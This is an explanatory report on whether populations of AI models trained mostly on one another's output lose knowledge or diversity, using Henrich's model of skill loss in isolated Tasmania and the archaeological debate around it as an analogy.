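# Do AI systems that learn only from one another degrade? Isolation, lost diversity and stagnation in self-training populations

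## What it means for AI systems to learn only from one another

Language models learn from text. For most of these models' history, people wrote nearly all of that text, but models now produce a growing share of what later models train on. A *self-training population* is a set of models or agents that learn mostly from the set's own output. Two cases, one human and one artificial, suggest why such a population might be a concern.

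Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Europeans who began arriving in the eighteenth century found societies with a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the 200-kilometre strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have since found that bone tools grew scarcer on the island and then disappeared. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this happened because too few people remained in contact to maintain the hardest skills, though others interpret the record differently.

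In a small experiment, Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple language model on part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, trained a successor on that model's output, and continued this way for twelve generations. By the end, four in five of the rarer words had disappeared, and a typical sample read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

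Does a population without outside input predictably get worse, and what prevents it? The answer depends largely on how we define "worse" and "outside." It also helps to know how a model learns.

### How a model learns from text and writes it

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model assigns "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08.

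Training goes through text one position at a time and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to raise the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so it is large when the probability was low and close to zero when it was high. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next word. Developers call the first and largest round of this training *pretraining*, and any later round on a smaller body of text *fine-tuning*. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the text, so if another model wrote it, that model's habits and mistakes count as correct answers.

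To write, the model draws a word at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This is *sampling*. *Temperature* is a setting, written τ, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If the network gives word *i* a score $u_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model learned them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59 and reduces that of "that" from .08 to .02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of .95 and "that" practically never appears. Lowering the temperature helps because there are so many improbable words that unadjusted sampling picks one fairly often and produces strange sentences, even though each word is unlikely. This is sensible for a user with a single question, but it looks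 worse if the samples become training text. A later model trained on output sampled at 0.5 will learn a probability of .02 for "that" instead of .08.

Random sampling does damage even at a temperature of 1. A word that makes up one ten-thousandth of a model's output has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from a sample of ten thousand words. If it is absent, a new model trained from scratch on that sample cannot learn it. *Drift* is change in how common variants are that comes only from chance in sampling.

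The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is *perplexity*, which is the average penalty on a passage the model did not train on, with the logarithm undone. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a model that always gives the right word a probability of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In Le's Darwin experiment, perplexity grew by a factor of 7.7, which means the geometric average of the probabilities given to Darwin's actual next words fell to about an eighth of its earlier value. The test passage has to be human writing for this to mean much, because a model that has drifted far from human prose may still predict its own output very well.

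A *generation* is one round in which new models train on what the previous ones produced, and a *lineage* is a sequence of models, each of which learns at least partly from the output of the one before. *Synthetic data* are training data that a model produced. *Fresh data* come from outside the lineage, usually from people. Models in a lineage can train on any mixture of the two. In a *closed loop*, the data, the training targets and the judgements of quality all come from the models themselves, which is a stricter condition than the absence of fresh data.

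Experiments differ in what one generation passes to the next. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tune the same pretrained model afresh for each generation, so only text is passed on. Le ran some lineages that way and in others started each generation from its predecessor's weights. A lineage that restarts from a pretrained model is less isolated than it looks, because every generation starts from the same original weights, which already contain a great deal learned from human writing.

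### Loss, narrowing and stagnation

*Model collapse* is the common name for the degradation of these lineages. In the broadest sense, it means losing accuracy or variety over generations of training on synthetic data, but researchers define it differently. Guo and colleagues note that Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions. A report that a lineage collapsed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters measured.

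This report distinguishes three outcomes. *Loss* means that a population no longer has some knowledge or skill it once had. *Narrowing* means that its outputs become less varied, whether or not their quality falls. *Stagnation* means that it gains no new knowledge or ability, even if it has lost none.

Evidence about diversity is often mistaken for evidence about knowledge. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that a model's answers can stay correct over generations while becoming less diverse, so a decline in diversity doesn't establish that knowledge has been lost. Preserving diversity doesn't guarantee that knowledge is preserved, either. When Le kept the synthetic sentences richest in rare words, the lineage retained more of its vocabulary than an unfiltered one but predicted human text less well, because the filter also kept the errors surrounding those words.

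Stagnation is especially easy to mistake for loss. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which most Australian archaeologists take to mean that people gave up fishing. Bassett has suggested that the bones came from the guts of butchered seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Henrich replies that this would only move fishing from "lost" to "never evolved", and that either would be equally puzzling in a cool maritime climate. That may be a fair defence of his model, which does not depend on fishing, but the two are very different evidence about isolation. A skill that disappears after contact ends suggests that isolated populations get worse, while one that never appeared suggests at most that they fail to get better. A short list of tools at a single date cannot distinguish loss from stagnation, and neither can a single low test score from the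 latest model in a lineage, because both need an earlier measurement for comparison.

A population can also improve at one thing while it loses another. Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools dwindled over roughly the same period, so a claim that a population got worse has to specify what it got worse at.

None of these terms quite covers another kind of failure, the *stale answer*, which was true in an earlier generation and is false now. Even if *copying fidelity*, the probability that an item of knowledge survives being copied once, were perfect, the answer would still be wrong because the world has changed.

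### Four kinds of isolation

The Tasmanians had lost contact with other populations, but they still got feedback from the world, since a badly made spear missed and a badly made cloak let in the cold. They could also see who among them was good at what, and Henrich's explanation assumes that they did. Le's Darwin lineage had neither source of feedback when it ran on synthetic data alone. The two opening cases therefore involve different conditions, and "isolated" needs to be divided into more specific terms. A population may lack new human text, human judgement, tests against the world, or contact with other populations, and it can lack any one of these while having the rest.

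AI systems can learn from human judgement as well as from human text. Developers often ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) liken the model to a student who produces many solutions and the people to teachers who pick the best. A lineage of models trained this way might never receive new human text, but it would still be learning from people through their choices.

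Tests against the world do not require people's opinions. A *verifier* is a procedure that judges an output by something other than the model that produced it, such as a proof checker or a test that runs a piece of code to see whether it works. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games. Brinkmann and colleagues recount that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and reached a superhuman level. Nobody graded its moves and it had no rival programs to imitate, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, regardless of how the program judged its own play. Because those rules served as a verifier, AlphaGo Zero does not prove that AI systems can do without outside input. Le's garbled Darwin came from a lineage with no verifier, so it does not prove that every system without human data must decay.

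Contact with another population can be quite limited. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues had a larger language model score passages written by a smaller one, then trained the next generation on only the top 70 per cent. The larger model had learned from human text of its own. A population can therefore receive outside information without new human text, human judgement or verifiers, as long as it has contact with another population that has learned different things.

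Le observes that the remedies known to work against collapse, including fresh data, retained human data, verifiers and human curation, all bring in information from outside the loop. If that is right, we need to ask which of these channels remain open in any actual AI population and how much information comes through them, not just whether the population receives new human data.

### Who made the comparison, and how well its parts match

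Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas and practices change as people pass them on. In 2023, Brinkmann, Henrich and colleagues applied its three basic processes (variation, transmission and selection) to intelligent machines. Their article is mostly about how machines affect human culture, and it mentions machines that learn from machine-made content only in one line of a table of "tentative conjectures". *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a one-page letter to *Nature* by Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024), directly linked cultural evolution to model collapse.

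In May 2026, Guo and colleagues reported experiments on the comparison, using self-training over ten generations with two models of seven billion weights each. They took their human evidence from studies of how language changes as it passes down a chain of learners, not from Tasmania. They describe the match as a structural correspondence and explicitly say it is not a mathematical equivalence. Le added Henrich's account of skill loss that November. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applied the comparison to people, arguing that reliance on generative AI can reduce variety among them and slow their cultural evolution. This matters for models too, because people write most of the fresh data.

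The table sets out the parts of Henrich's picture beside their nearest counterparts in model training.

| Part of the picture | Among people | In model training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Someone who picks up a craft by imitating another person | A model that trains on its predecessor's output | Fair. Both rebuild an ability from another's behaviour, but a model learns a vast number of things at once |
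| Skill (*z*) | A measure of how well someone makes, say, a net | Whether a lineage still has a word, or how accurately it states facts | Loose. *z* comes in degrees; a word is there or it isn't |
| Copying error | Copies typically fall short by an amount α and scatter by an amount β, so a few beat the original | Rare items miss the sample, and the new model fits the rest imperfectly | Loose. Plain sampling has no counterpart to the lucky copy that beats the original |
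| Choice of whom to copy | Everyone imitates the most skilled person | A filter selects which outputs go into training | Loose. Many experiments use no filter, and some filters favour the typical over the good |
| Size of the pool (*N*) | The number of learners in contact with one another | The amount of text sampled, or the number of different models | Loose |
| Contact with the mainland | Skilled people elsewhere to learn from | Fresh data, or output from another lineage | Fair. Le treats fresh data as migrants |

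The comparison is most likely to mislead on pool size. The relevant measure is the *effective population size*, the number of independent learners that would behave as the actual population does. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 people for Tasmania and reduces it to about 800 by excluding children, allowing for the division of crafts between men and women, and then excluding older people unlikely to learn anything new. There is no equivalent count for models. A million running copies of one model share the same weights and so tend to make the same errors, which makes them close to a single learner with a very large output. Le's calculations for the Darwin lineage use the number of words in each generation's training text in place of population size. More text from one model reduces drift, but it doesn't add independent attempts at a skill, as more people would.

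Le also treats drift as the same structure that Henrich described, but Henrich discusses drift as a separate explanation of the Tasmanian losses and gives reasons to doubt that it is enough. He argues that imitation of the skilled will usually outweigh drift, that drift cannot explain how complicated skills build up, and that it is unlikely to single out the most complex practices. His model predicts the loss of skills that are hard to learn, whereas drift in a word model removes rare words, which need not be hard to copy. In both cases copying loses something that outsiders could put back, but the word experiments do not support the inference from Tasmania that AI systems will lose their most difficult abilities first.

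More general cautions support the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the transmission channels and exploration biases of AI systems as "partially incommensurable with our own". Le writes that the wider parallel between the layers of model training and those of biological adaptation is "not one of mechanism", and that the results that transfer are those that depend only on rates, costs and channels. On that view, a calculation of how quickly a population loses knowledge, and how much must come in to replace it, may carry over from people to models, but an explanation that depends on how a person learns to make a bone point probably won't.

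## Henrich's model of skill loss in small populations

Henrich's model calculates how a population's average skill changes from one generation to the next using three quantities: the number of people learning the skill, how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and how much the copies vary.

Suppose apprentices lose a little of any skill they copy. If each copies one adult picked at random, average skill falls every generation. If each can watch two adults and copy the better one, their teachers are more skilled than the average adult, which makes up for part of the loss, and choosing among three or four helps more. Skill accumulates once the gain from choosing exceeds the loss from copying, which is more likely in a larger population because apprentices have more adults to choose from.

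### Deriving the equation

Give each of *N* people a skill level *z*. Write $\bar z$ for the average and $z_h$ for the skill of the best person, whom everyone in the next generation tries to copy. Henrich starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(f,z) + E(f\,\Delta z)$$

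Here *f* is the relative amount of attention that learners pay to each person. The first term is large when skilled people attract most of the learners. The second is the average gain or loss in copying, weighted by who gets copied. Since everybody copies the best person, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = (z_h - \bar z) + \Delta z_h$$

The part in brackets is the best person's lead over the average, and $\Delta z_h$ is the average error learners make in copying that person.

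To quantify these, Henrich uses the *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Statisticians often use it for extremes, such as the worst flood of each year. Because of the long tail, its mean lies 0.577β above its peak, or mode, where β measures the spread and 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded. A learner's result comes from a Gumbel distribution whose peak is α below the expert's skill. A typical copy is therefore worse than the original by α, but a few are better. On average, the learner's skill minus the expert's is −α + 0.577β.

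The best person's lead follows from the formula for the curve. The probability that one draw from a Gumbel distribution with its peak at *a* falls below some level *x* is $\exp(-e^{-(x-a)/\beta})$. The best of *N* draws falls below *x* only if all of them do, so its probability is that expression raised to the power *N*:

$$\left[\exp\left(-e^{-(x-a)/\beta}\right)\right]^N = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a-\beta \ln N)/\beta}\right)$$

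This is the same curve moved to the right by β ln *N*, so the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* ahead of the mean. Adding the copying error gives Henrich's main result:

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. It is zero at a critical population size of

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

Only the ratio α/β determines whether a population of a given size can keep a skill. The absolute sizes of α and β determine how fast the skill improves or decays.

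### A worked example

For example, a hard skill has α/β = 8, an easy one has α/β = 5, and the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

| | Hard skill (α/β = 8) | Easy skill (α/β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical size *N*\* | about 1,670 | about 83 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners, in units of β | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners, in units of β | −0.52 | +2.48 |
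| Chance that a given learner beats the expert | 1 in about 2,980 | 1 in about 150 |

With the hard skill, a generation of 4,000 has about a three-in-four chance of producing someone who surpasses the old expert. A generation of 1,000 has less than a three-in-ten chance, so in most generations the best teacher is worse than the last one. With the easy skill, even 1,000 learners will usually include several who do better than their teacher.

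Henrich's own example uses ratios of 7 and 9 and the same fall in the number of learners. He says the harder skill improves slowly at 4,000 learners, but a ratio of 9 gives a critical size of about 4,550. The skill would therefore already be declining slightly, though this error doesn't affect his argument.

### What the equation implies

A shrinking population loses only some of its skills. A population of 4,000 can maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 8.9, and one of 1,000 up to about 7.5. If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, only skills between those limits switch from improvement to decay. Easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, and the larger population could not maintain the harder ones either. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared.

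Henrich's example of a hard skill is making bone-tipped arrows in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Each arrow took 14 steps and seven tools, four of them made only for that job, and small mistakes in straightening the wood or fixing the feathers could ruin it. He contrasts this with Tasmanian women's diving for crustaceans, which took strength and a lot of practice but probably less careful study of an expert. Henrich was judging which skills have high ratios; he did not measure α or β for any craft, and he hoped that experimental archaeologists would.

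In the equation, a population below the critical size with fixed α and β loses the same amount of skill every generation, forever. Henrich argues that the decline stops because people end up with simpler tools that are easier to copy, such as throwing clubs and one-piece spears in place of boomerangs and barbed spears. The ratio α/β falls until the population is large enough to maintain the skills that remain. He therefore predicts a poorer but stable toolkit, and explicitly rejects a decline across the whole culture.

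Raising β while α stays the same makes learners' mistakes more varied, which speeds up improvement. When learners interpret the same demonstration differently, one of them is more likely to find something better by accident. The derivation assumes that their errors are independent, so a thousand people who all make the same mistake count as one draw.

*N* covers everyone learners can observe and copy, including people in other groups. Tasmania's *N* could have fallen sharply when the sea cut the island off, even if nobody on it died. Derex and Mesoudi's (2020) review of later work, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, reports simulations of Henrich's model with several subpopulations, in which increasing migration had much the same effect as enlarging an isolated population. A small group with good contacts may therefore keep skills that a larger isolated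 one loses.

### How this differs from drift

Drift can remove a skill that everybody finds easy to copy. Henrich imagines a group of ten adults, in which eight make barbed spears and two make simple ones. If the next generation has twenty people, we would expect sixteen to make barbed spears, but in a group this small, chance might leave only eight. After a few accidents like this, nobody makes barbed spears, even if they are the better weapon. In Henrich's own model, everyone instead tries to copy the best spear-maker, and the skill decays because too few people match that person.

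Henrich doubts that drift explains the loss of skills in Tasmania, for four reasons. The first is that imitation of skilled people usually outweighs drift, except where people mostly copy their parents. The second is that drift cannot build up difficult skills.

His third reason is that people can reinvent a lost skill, such as making warm clothing on a cold island, whereas a gene lost from an island population returns only through a rare mutation. If chance alone had removed useful skills, Henrich argues, somebody would have brought them back during the following millennia. In his own model, gifted individuals can reinvent a lost skill repeatedly, but their pupils copy it less well, the pupils' pupils do worse still, and the skill disappears again, perhaps without leaving any archaeological trace.

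The last reason is the pattern of losses. Under drift, one skill should disappear and later return, and then another should disappear. Henrich says the simplest drift models are more likely to remove simple technologies than complex ones, but he reads the Tasmanian record as a one-way loss of complex technologies.

The argument from reinvention seems the weakest of these. Henrich says elsewhere in the paper that the improvements left to make in a mature craft are the ones individuals find hard to work out. If so, a craft lost by accident, through drift, could also stay lost for a very long time. Drift could eliminate difficult skills more often than easy ones if only a few people master them. Henrich calls for simulations that combine both processes and look for patterns that would distinguish them.

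### Do learners have to copy the best?

Henrich's model assumes that every learner copies the most skilled person in the population. Not every Tasmanian could have found and watched the best bone-worker on the island, but Henrich defends the assumption as conservative. A skill is most likely to survive when everyone learns from the best teacher, so if it decays even then, it should decay more readily when people choose badly.

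Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepted this defence for explanations of loss but not for explanations of progress, where assuming that learners choose their teachers perfectly makes the result too easy to get. He tested other ways of learning in a related simulation by Powell, Shennan and Thomas, in which learners first copy a parent and may then copy a more skilled adult, with a preference for the most skilled. When learners instead chose the second teacher at random, population size made almost no difference except in very small groups. It made no difference when they conformed by choosing somebody close to the most common skill level.

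Four years later, Vaesen and three archaeologists, including Collard, criticized the model more strongly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that Henrich's result depends on people copying the most skilled person, and that no evidence justifies this assumption for any ancient population. They cited studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mostly from their parents, and others in which they also learn from more distant relatives, the majority or people outside the family.

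Henrich's defence shows that poor choice of teachers makes a skill harder to keep, but not that a shrinking population causes the loss. If everyone copied at random or followed the majority, a large population would be no better than a small one at keeping a hard skill, and the rising sea would have made no difference. The explanation therefore works only if at least some people seek out skilled teachers.

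Henrich had partly anticipated this. In an extension of the model, learners copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and a parent the rest of the time:

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)]$$

Change is slower, but the critical size is the same as before. Replying to the 2016 critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) point out that purely parental copying is the case *p* = 0, and that any preference for skill brings the population effect back. They also argue that the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite show people learning from a parent first, then updating if they see somebody more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, also learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

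However, the equation gives no change when *p* is zero, so the extension optimistically assumes that children on average match their parents. Henrich applies the copying loss only to people who learn from experts. If children lost as much from their parents' skill as other learners lose from an expert's, a population that learned only from parents would become less skilled whatever its size, and a mixed population would need more than *N*\* people to maintain its skill.

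Henrich and colleagues reply that people combine conformity with a preference for copying the successful. A young hunter might pick out the three best hunters in the community and do what most of them do, which reduces copying errors while keeping the benefit of good teachers. They cite laboratory studies in which people relied more on success than on conformity when some options clearly gave better results. They also note that later models with networks, conformist learners or skills that people either have or lack make similar predictions.

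Learners may not be able to see skill directly, only results such as how much meat a hunter brings home, which depends partly on luck. Henrich shows that selection still works in this case, but more weakly. Its strength is proportional to how much the skill contributes to success and how strongly success attracts learners.

Pure conformity and purely parental copying seem about as unrealistic as a whole island copying one expert, so the direction of Henrich's effect probably holds. Its size is much less certain. With *p* at 0.1, the hard skill in the worked example would lose only about 0.05β per generation, which some other change could easily outweigh.

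### The shape of the skill distribution

Bentley and O'Brien suspected the result might come from the Gumbel distribution, whose long tail makes exceptional learners relatively common. Henrich had tried one alternative, the logistic distribution, and found no qualitative difference. That was a weak test, because the logistic's upper tail thins out at the same rate as the Gumbel's.

Vaesen replaced Henrich's Gumbel distribution with a normal one, which has a much thinner tail. The population effect remained but was weaker, so it takes a larger fall in population to explain the same loss of skill. With equal variances, going from 4,000 to 1,000 learners reduces the best person's lead by about 1.1 standard deviations under the Gumbel distribution but only about 0.4 under the normal one. Vaesen thought this difference was too small to undermine Henrich's account of Tasmania.

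He also doubted the argument for using the Gumbel distribution. A grandmaster surrounded by novices might produce such a distribution of skill, but the relevant group is the adults available as teachers, who are less likely to differ so much. In reply, Derex and Mesoudi point to later empirical work that found the Gumbel a reasonable approximation of the outcomes of social learning.

### What counts as a complex skill

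In Henrich's model, a skill is complex if α/β is high. Vaesen found this measure counterintuitive. A skill with α = β = 9 has the same ratio as one with α = β = 0.1, yet the average copy falls short by 3.8 units for the first and only 0.04 for the second. He preferred to measure complexity by this average shortfall.

A deeper objection concerns how the parts of a skill fit together. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) follows the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon in defining complexity as how much the parts of something depend on one another. The paper models a technique as a string of elements, each done in one of two ways. The value of each element depends on how it and a set number of others are done, and the skill of the whole is the average of these values.

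In such a technique, a small mistake can do a lot of damage. With 50 elements and a 1 per cent chance of miscopying each one, about 39 per cent of copies contain at least one error. If every element depends on all the others, a single error changes the value of all 50. Even a change that improves one step will probably spoil a good design.

Querbes and colleagues compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. When learners favoured better teachers in proportion to their skill, the larger population did better at simple techniques but lost its advantage at very complex ones, because good teachers no longer stood out enough for learners to find them and good techniques didn't survive copying. In some of the most complex settings, even a population of 10,000 did no better than one of 10. When every learner could identify and copy the single best teacher, the larger population mostly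 kept its advantage, except where copying errors were frequent.

Henrich and colleagues answer objections to the definition of complexity by separating the model from its measurement. The equation describes skill and does not mention complexity, a term Henrich introduced when he needed to measure real tools and used an existing count of their types and parts. This is a fair reply to an argument about words, but the simulation also changes how errors affect a skill. In Henrich's model, learners typically fall short by the same amount however intricate the design is, whereas a nearly correct copy of a technique whose parts depend closely on one another may be useless. For such skills, extra people help much less unless learners are very good at recognising the best work.

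### Can a shrinking population compensate?

Henrich's account of how decline ends requires people to respond to falling skill by switching to something easier. Vaesen and colleagues, drawing on a critique by Andersson and Read, argue that this is only one of several possible responses. They imagine a population that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses members to disease, and then catches only 90 because its net-fishing has got worse. It could switch to hand-lines, but it could also eat more of something else, trade, or keep using its nets because it has fewer people to feed.

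In Henrich's model, a population below the critical size loses more skill every generation, whereas the example shows only a single drop. A catch of 90 would therefore be followed by a smaller one. Carrying on as before would only delay the loss of net-fishing, unless the people found a way to copy the skill better or learned it from outsiders.

Their other suggestion is harder to answer. Skill depends heavily on practice, and people who see a craft deteriorating can spend more time learning it, which lowers α in the model. With the hard skill in the worked example, 1,000 learners could stop the decline by cutting α by about 6 per cent while β stayed the same. A modest improvement in teaching can make up for the loss of three-quarters of the learners because population size enters the equation only through its logarithm.

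## Whether Tasmania and other human evidence support the model

Some researchers now call the loss of skills in a shrinking population "the Tasmanian effect", although archaeologists dispute that such a loss occurred in Tasmania.

The idea came from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated middens (heaps of discarded shells and bones) in the north-west of the island in the 1960s. The older layers contained fish bones and bone points, but the newer ones did not. Jones concluded that a small population, isolated for millennia, had forgotten how to fish, lost many of its tools, and perhaps lost the ability to make fire. Henrich accepted most of this but considered the claim about fire uncertain.

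Bone tools are the best-documented loss. People in Tasmania were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. By 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. An increase in stone tools could explain the changing ratio, but Henrich reports that bone tools also became less varied and less well made. European visitors who tried to record what Tasmanians owned never mentioned bone tools.

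The evidence about clothing is less direct. Wear on ancient bone tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothes, which Tasmanians presumably needed during the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins tied over their shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia had snug possum-skin cloaks.

Jones estimated that fish supplied about 21 per cent of the islanders' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, three times as much as wallabies. Fish bones then became rarer and eventually disappeared. Europeans later wrote that their catches amazed the Tasmanians, who were nonetheless disgusted when offered fish to eat. The disgust is odd if Tasmanians had only forgotten how to fish. Henrich suggests that people find slimy, smelly food disgusting unless they grow up with it, and notes that Tasmanians accepted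 the Europeans' bread but refused their butter. That is plausible, but the disgust would also fit a taboo, or a decision to give up fishing that later generations never had reason to revisit.

Tasmanian Aboriginal people live in Tasmania today, and some still practise crafts their ancestors practised when Europeans arrived, such as making shell necklaces. Rex Greeno, an Aboriginal elder, has built a 4.7-metre replica of the old bark canoes. Accounts of decline have harmed this community. Colonists used the belief that Tasmanians were a primitive, dying race to excuse taking their land, and the later myth that they had died out made it easier to dismiss their descendants' claims. Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind", whereas Henrich assumes in his model that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

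### Climate, cost and Tierra del Fuego

Several archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians abandoned some tools and practices because they were no longer worth the effort. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre may have protected people better than clothing as the climate cooled. Allen argued that it made sense to stop eating fish at that latitude, given the supply of seals and mutton-birds.

Henrich tests these explanations against Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees further south than southern Tasmania and has similar winds and vegetation. Two of its peoples, the Ona and the Yahgan, also moved about in small bands and ate seals, birds, shellfish and land animals. They fished with baited lines, nets and barbed spears, and hunted with bows, slings, snares and harpoons. They wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins in addition to grease. The Yahgan paddled sewn bark canoes, whereas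 Tasmanian women, on Henrich's account, often swam beside crude canoe-rafts, pulling them.

This is good evidence that a cold, wet coast does not make fishing or warm clothes pointless, but weaker evidence that population size explains the difference. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, but in Henrich's equation, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change in skill per generation, which would save only skills that were already close to the limit. Most of the difference would have to come from contact with larger groups to the north. Fuegian baskets, cradles and clothing resembled those made along the Chilean coast. However, the Fuegians also lacked fishhooks, fish traps, axes, drills and pottery, which Henrich thinks might be due to their partial isolation. Without a measure of how much contact they had, contact can be used to explain both the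 tools they had and the ones they lacked.

### The case against a Tasmanian decline

Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs because the sizes and species of the fish match what seals eat. Henrich objects that seal bones continue in the middens after fish bones stop, which is a real difficulty for Bassett. But Taylor's work on historical records gives another reason to doubt that Tasmanians stopped fishing, since the records suggest that some were eating fish when Europeans arrived. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) cite this work in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*. They admit that both Taylor's and Bassett's arguments have problems, but conclude that we can't treat the loss of fishing as a fact.

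They also argue that not fishing isn't necessarily harmful. Chemical evidence indicates that Britain's first farmers ate no seafood, even on the coast, yet their population seems to have grown dramatically.

Collard and colleagues then traced the claim that mainlanders had hundreds more tools back to Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian toolkit with a rough guess at the combined total for several peoples in south-eastern Australia. Researchers have made comparable counts for only five Aboriginal populations, and those counts cover only the tools people used to get food. The last column divides the number of parts by the number of tools.

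| Population | Tools | Parts | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. Their conclusion is clearly right for the number of tools, and the claim about hundreds of extra tools should be dropped. It is less convincing for the number of parts, since three of the other populations had at least twice as many. The Tiwi are weak evidence against the model, because they lived on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Henrich cites them as evidence for it. But Groote Eylandt is also an island, and the Tiwi numbered about 5,500, more than the usual estimate for Tasmania. Five populations are too few to settle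 whether the model is right.

The most damaging objection concerns bone points, which the critics consider the only artefacts that Tasmanians certainly stopped making. To make one, Vaesen and colleagues explain, you fracture a long bone and rub the broken end on something rough. After they gave this up, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, and mining and distributing ochre. Many of their songs, dances and stories would have been harder to learn than bone-working, too. According to Henrich's model, the hardest skills should disappear first, so a population that could maintain canoe-building should have had no trouble with sharpened bones. (The two sides disagree even about the canoes, which Henrich considers crude and fit only for limited transport.)

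Henrich and colleagues respond briefly that we need to consider bone tools as part of a wider set of skills. Knowing how to make the rest of a bow, for example, is useless without a bowstring. Similarly, bone points may be easy to make but the clothing made with them hard, and people who could no longer make the clothing would have little use for the points. This could save the model, but it would then depend on the loss of a hard skill that archaeologists have only inferred. Collard and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the link between points and clothing. If conditions changed so that people no longer needed such clothing, they would have stopped making the points for that reason.

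The slow pace of the decline doesn't show which explanation is right. Without measurements of α and β, we can't use Henrich's equation to calculate how long the loss should have taken, and demand for a tool can also fade over several thousand years. The population size is also uncertain. Pardoe found no evidence of much genetic drift between Tasmanians and Aboriginal people in Victoria, and suggested that the estimate of 4,000 people may be too low. A larger population would make the loss harder to explain by Henrich's mechanism.

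Henrich and eight co-authors replied to Vaesen and colleagues in 2016 but left Tasmania for a separate paper because it needed a detailed review, adding that "little hinges on this single example". The theory may not depend much on Tasmania, but the reply leaves the objection about bone points mostly unanswered. The evidence supports the loss of a simple tool some time after Tasmania became isolated, but does not establish that isolation caused the loss of complex skills.

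### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

People on other islands have lost useful crafts too. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the Torres Islands, north of the main islands of Vanuatu, where people had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were no use for fishing, although their ancestors must have arrived in something better. People on the nearby Banks Islands had also lost the ability to make canoes, and by the mid-nineteenth century some were gradually relearning it. Henrich acknowledges that this evidence is too thin to favour any particular model. Such examples also tend to exaggerate the effect, because small islands that kept their canoes attract less attention. A better test is to compare many populations, including those that lost nothing.

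The main rival explanation to population size is environmental risk. Torrence argued that people make more specialised tools where they are more likely to run short of food, and specialised tools tend to be more complex. Collard and colleagues identified eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation.

| Sample | Food source | Did population size matter? | What else mattered? |
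|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups in Oceania | Farming and fishing | Yes | The effect remained after allowing for risk |
| 40 groups worldwide | Farming and herding | Yes | Neither measure of risk was significant |
| 20 groups worldwide | Foraging | No | Risk |
| The same 20 groups, reanalysed | Foraging | No | Risk, and how much people moved about |
| 49 groups worldwide | Foraging | Not after allowing for risk and mobility | Risk |
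| 85 groups in western North America | Foraging | No | Risk |
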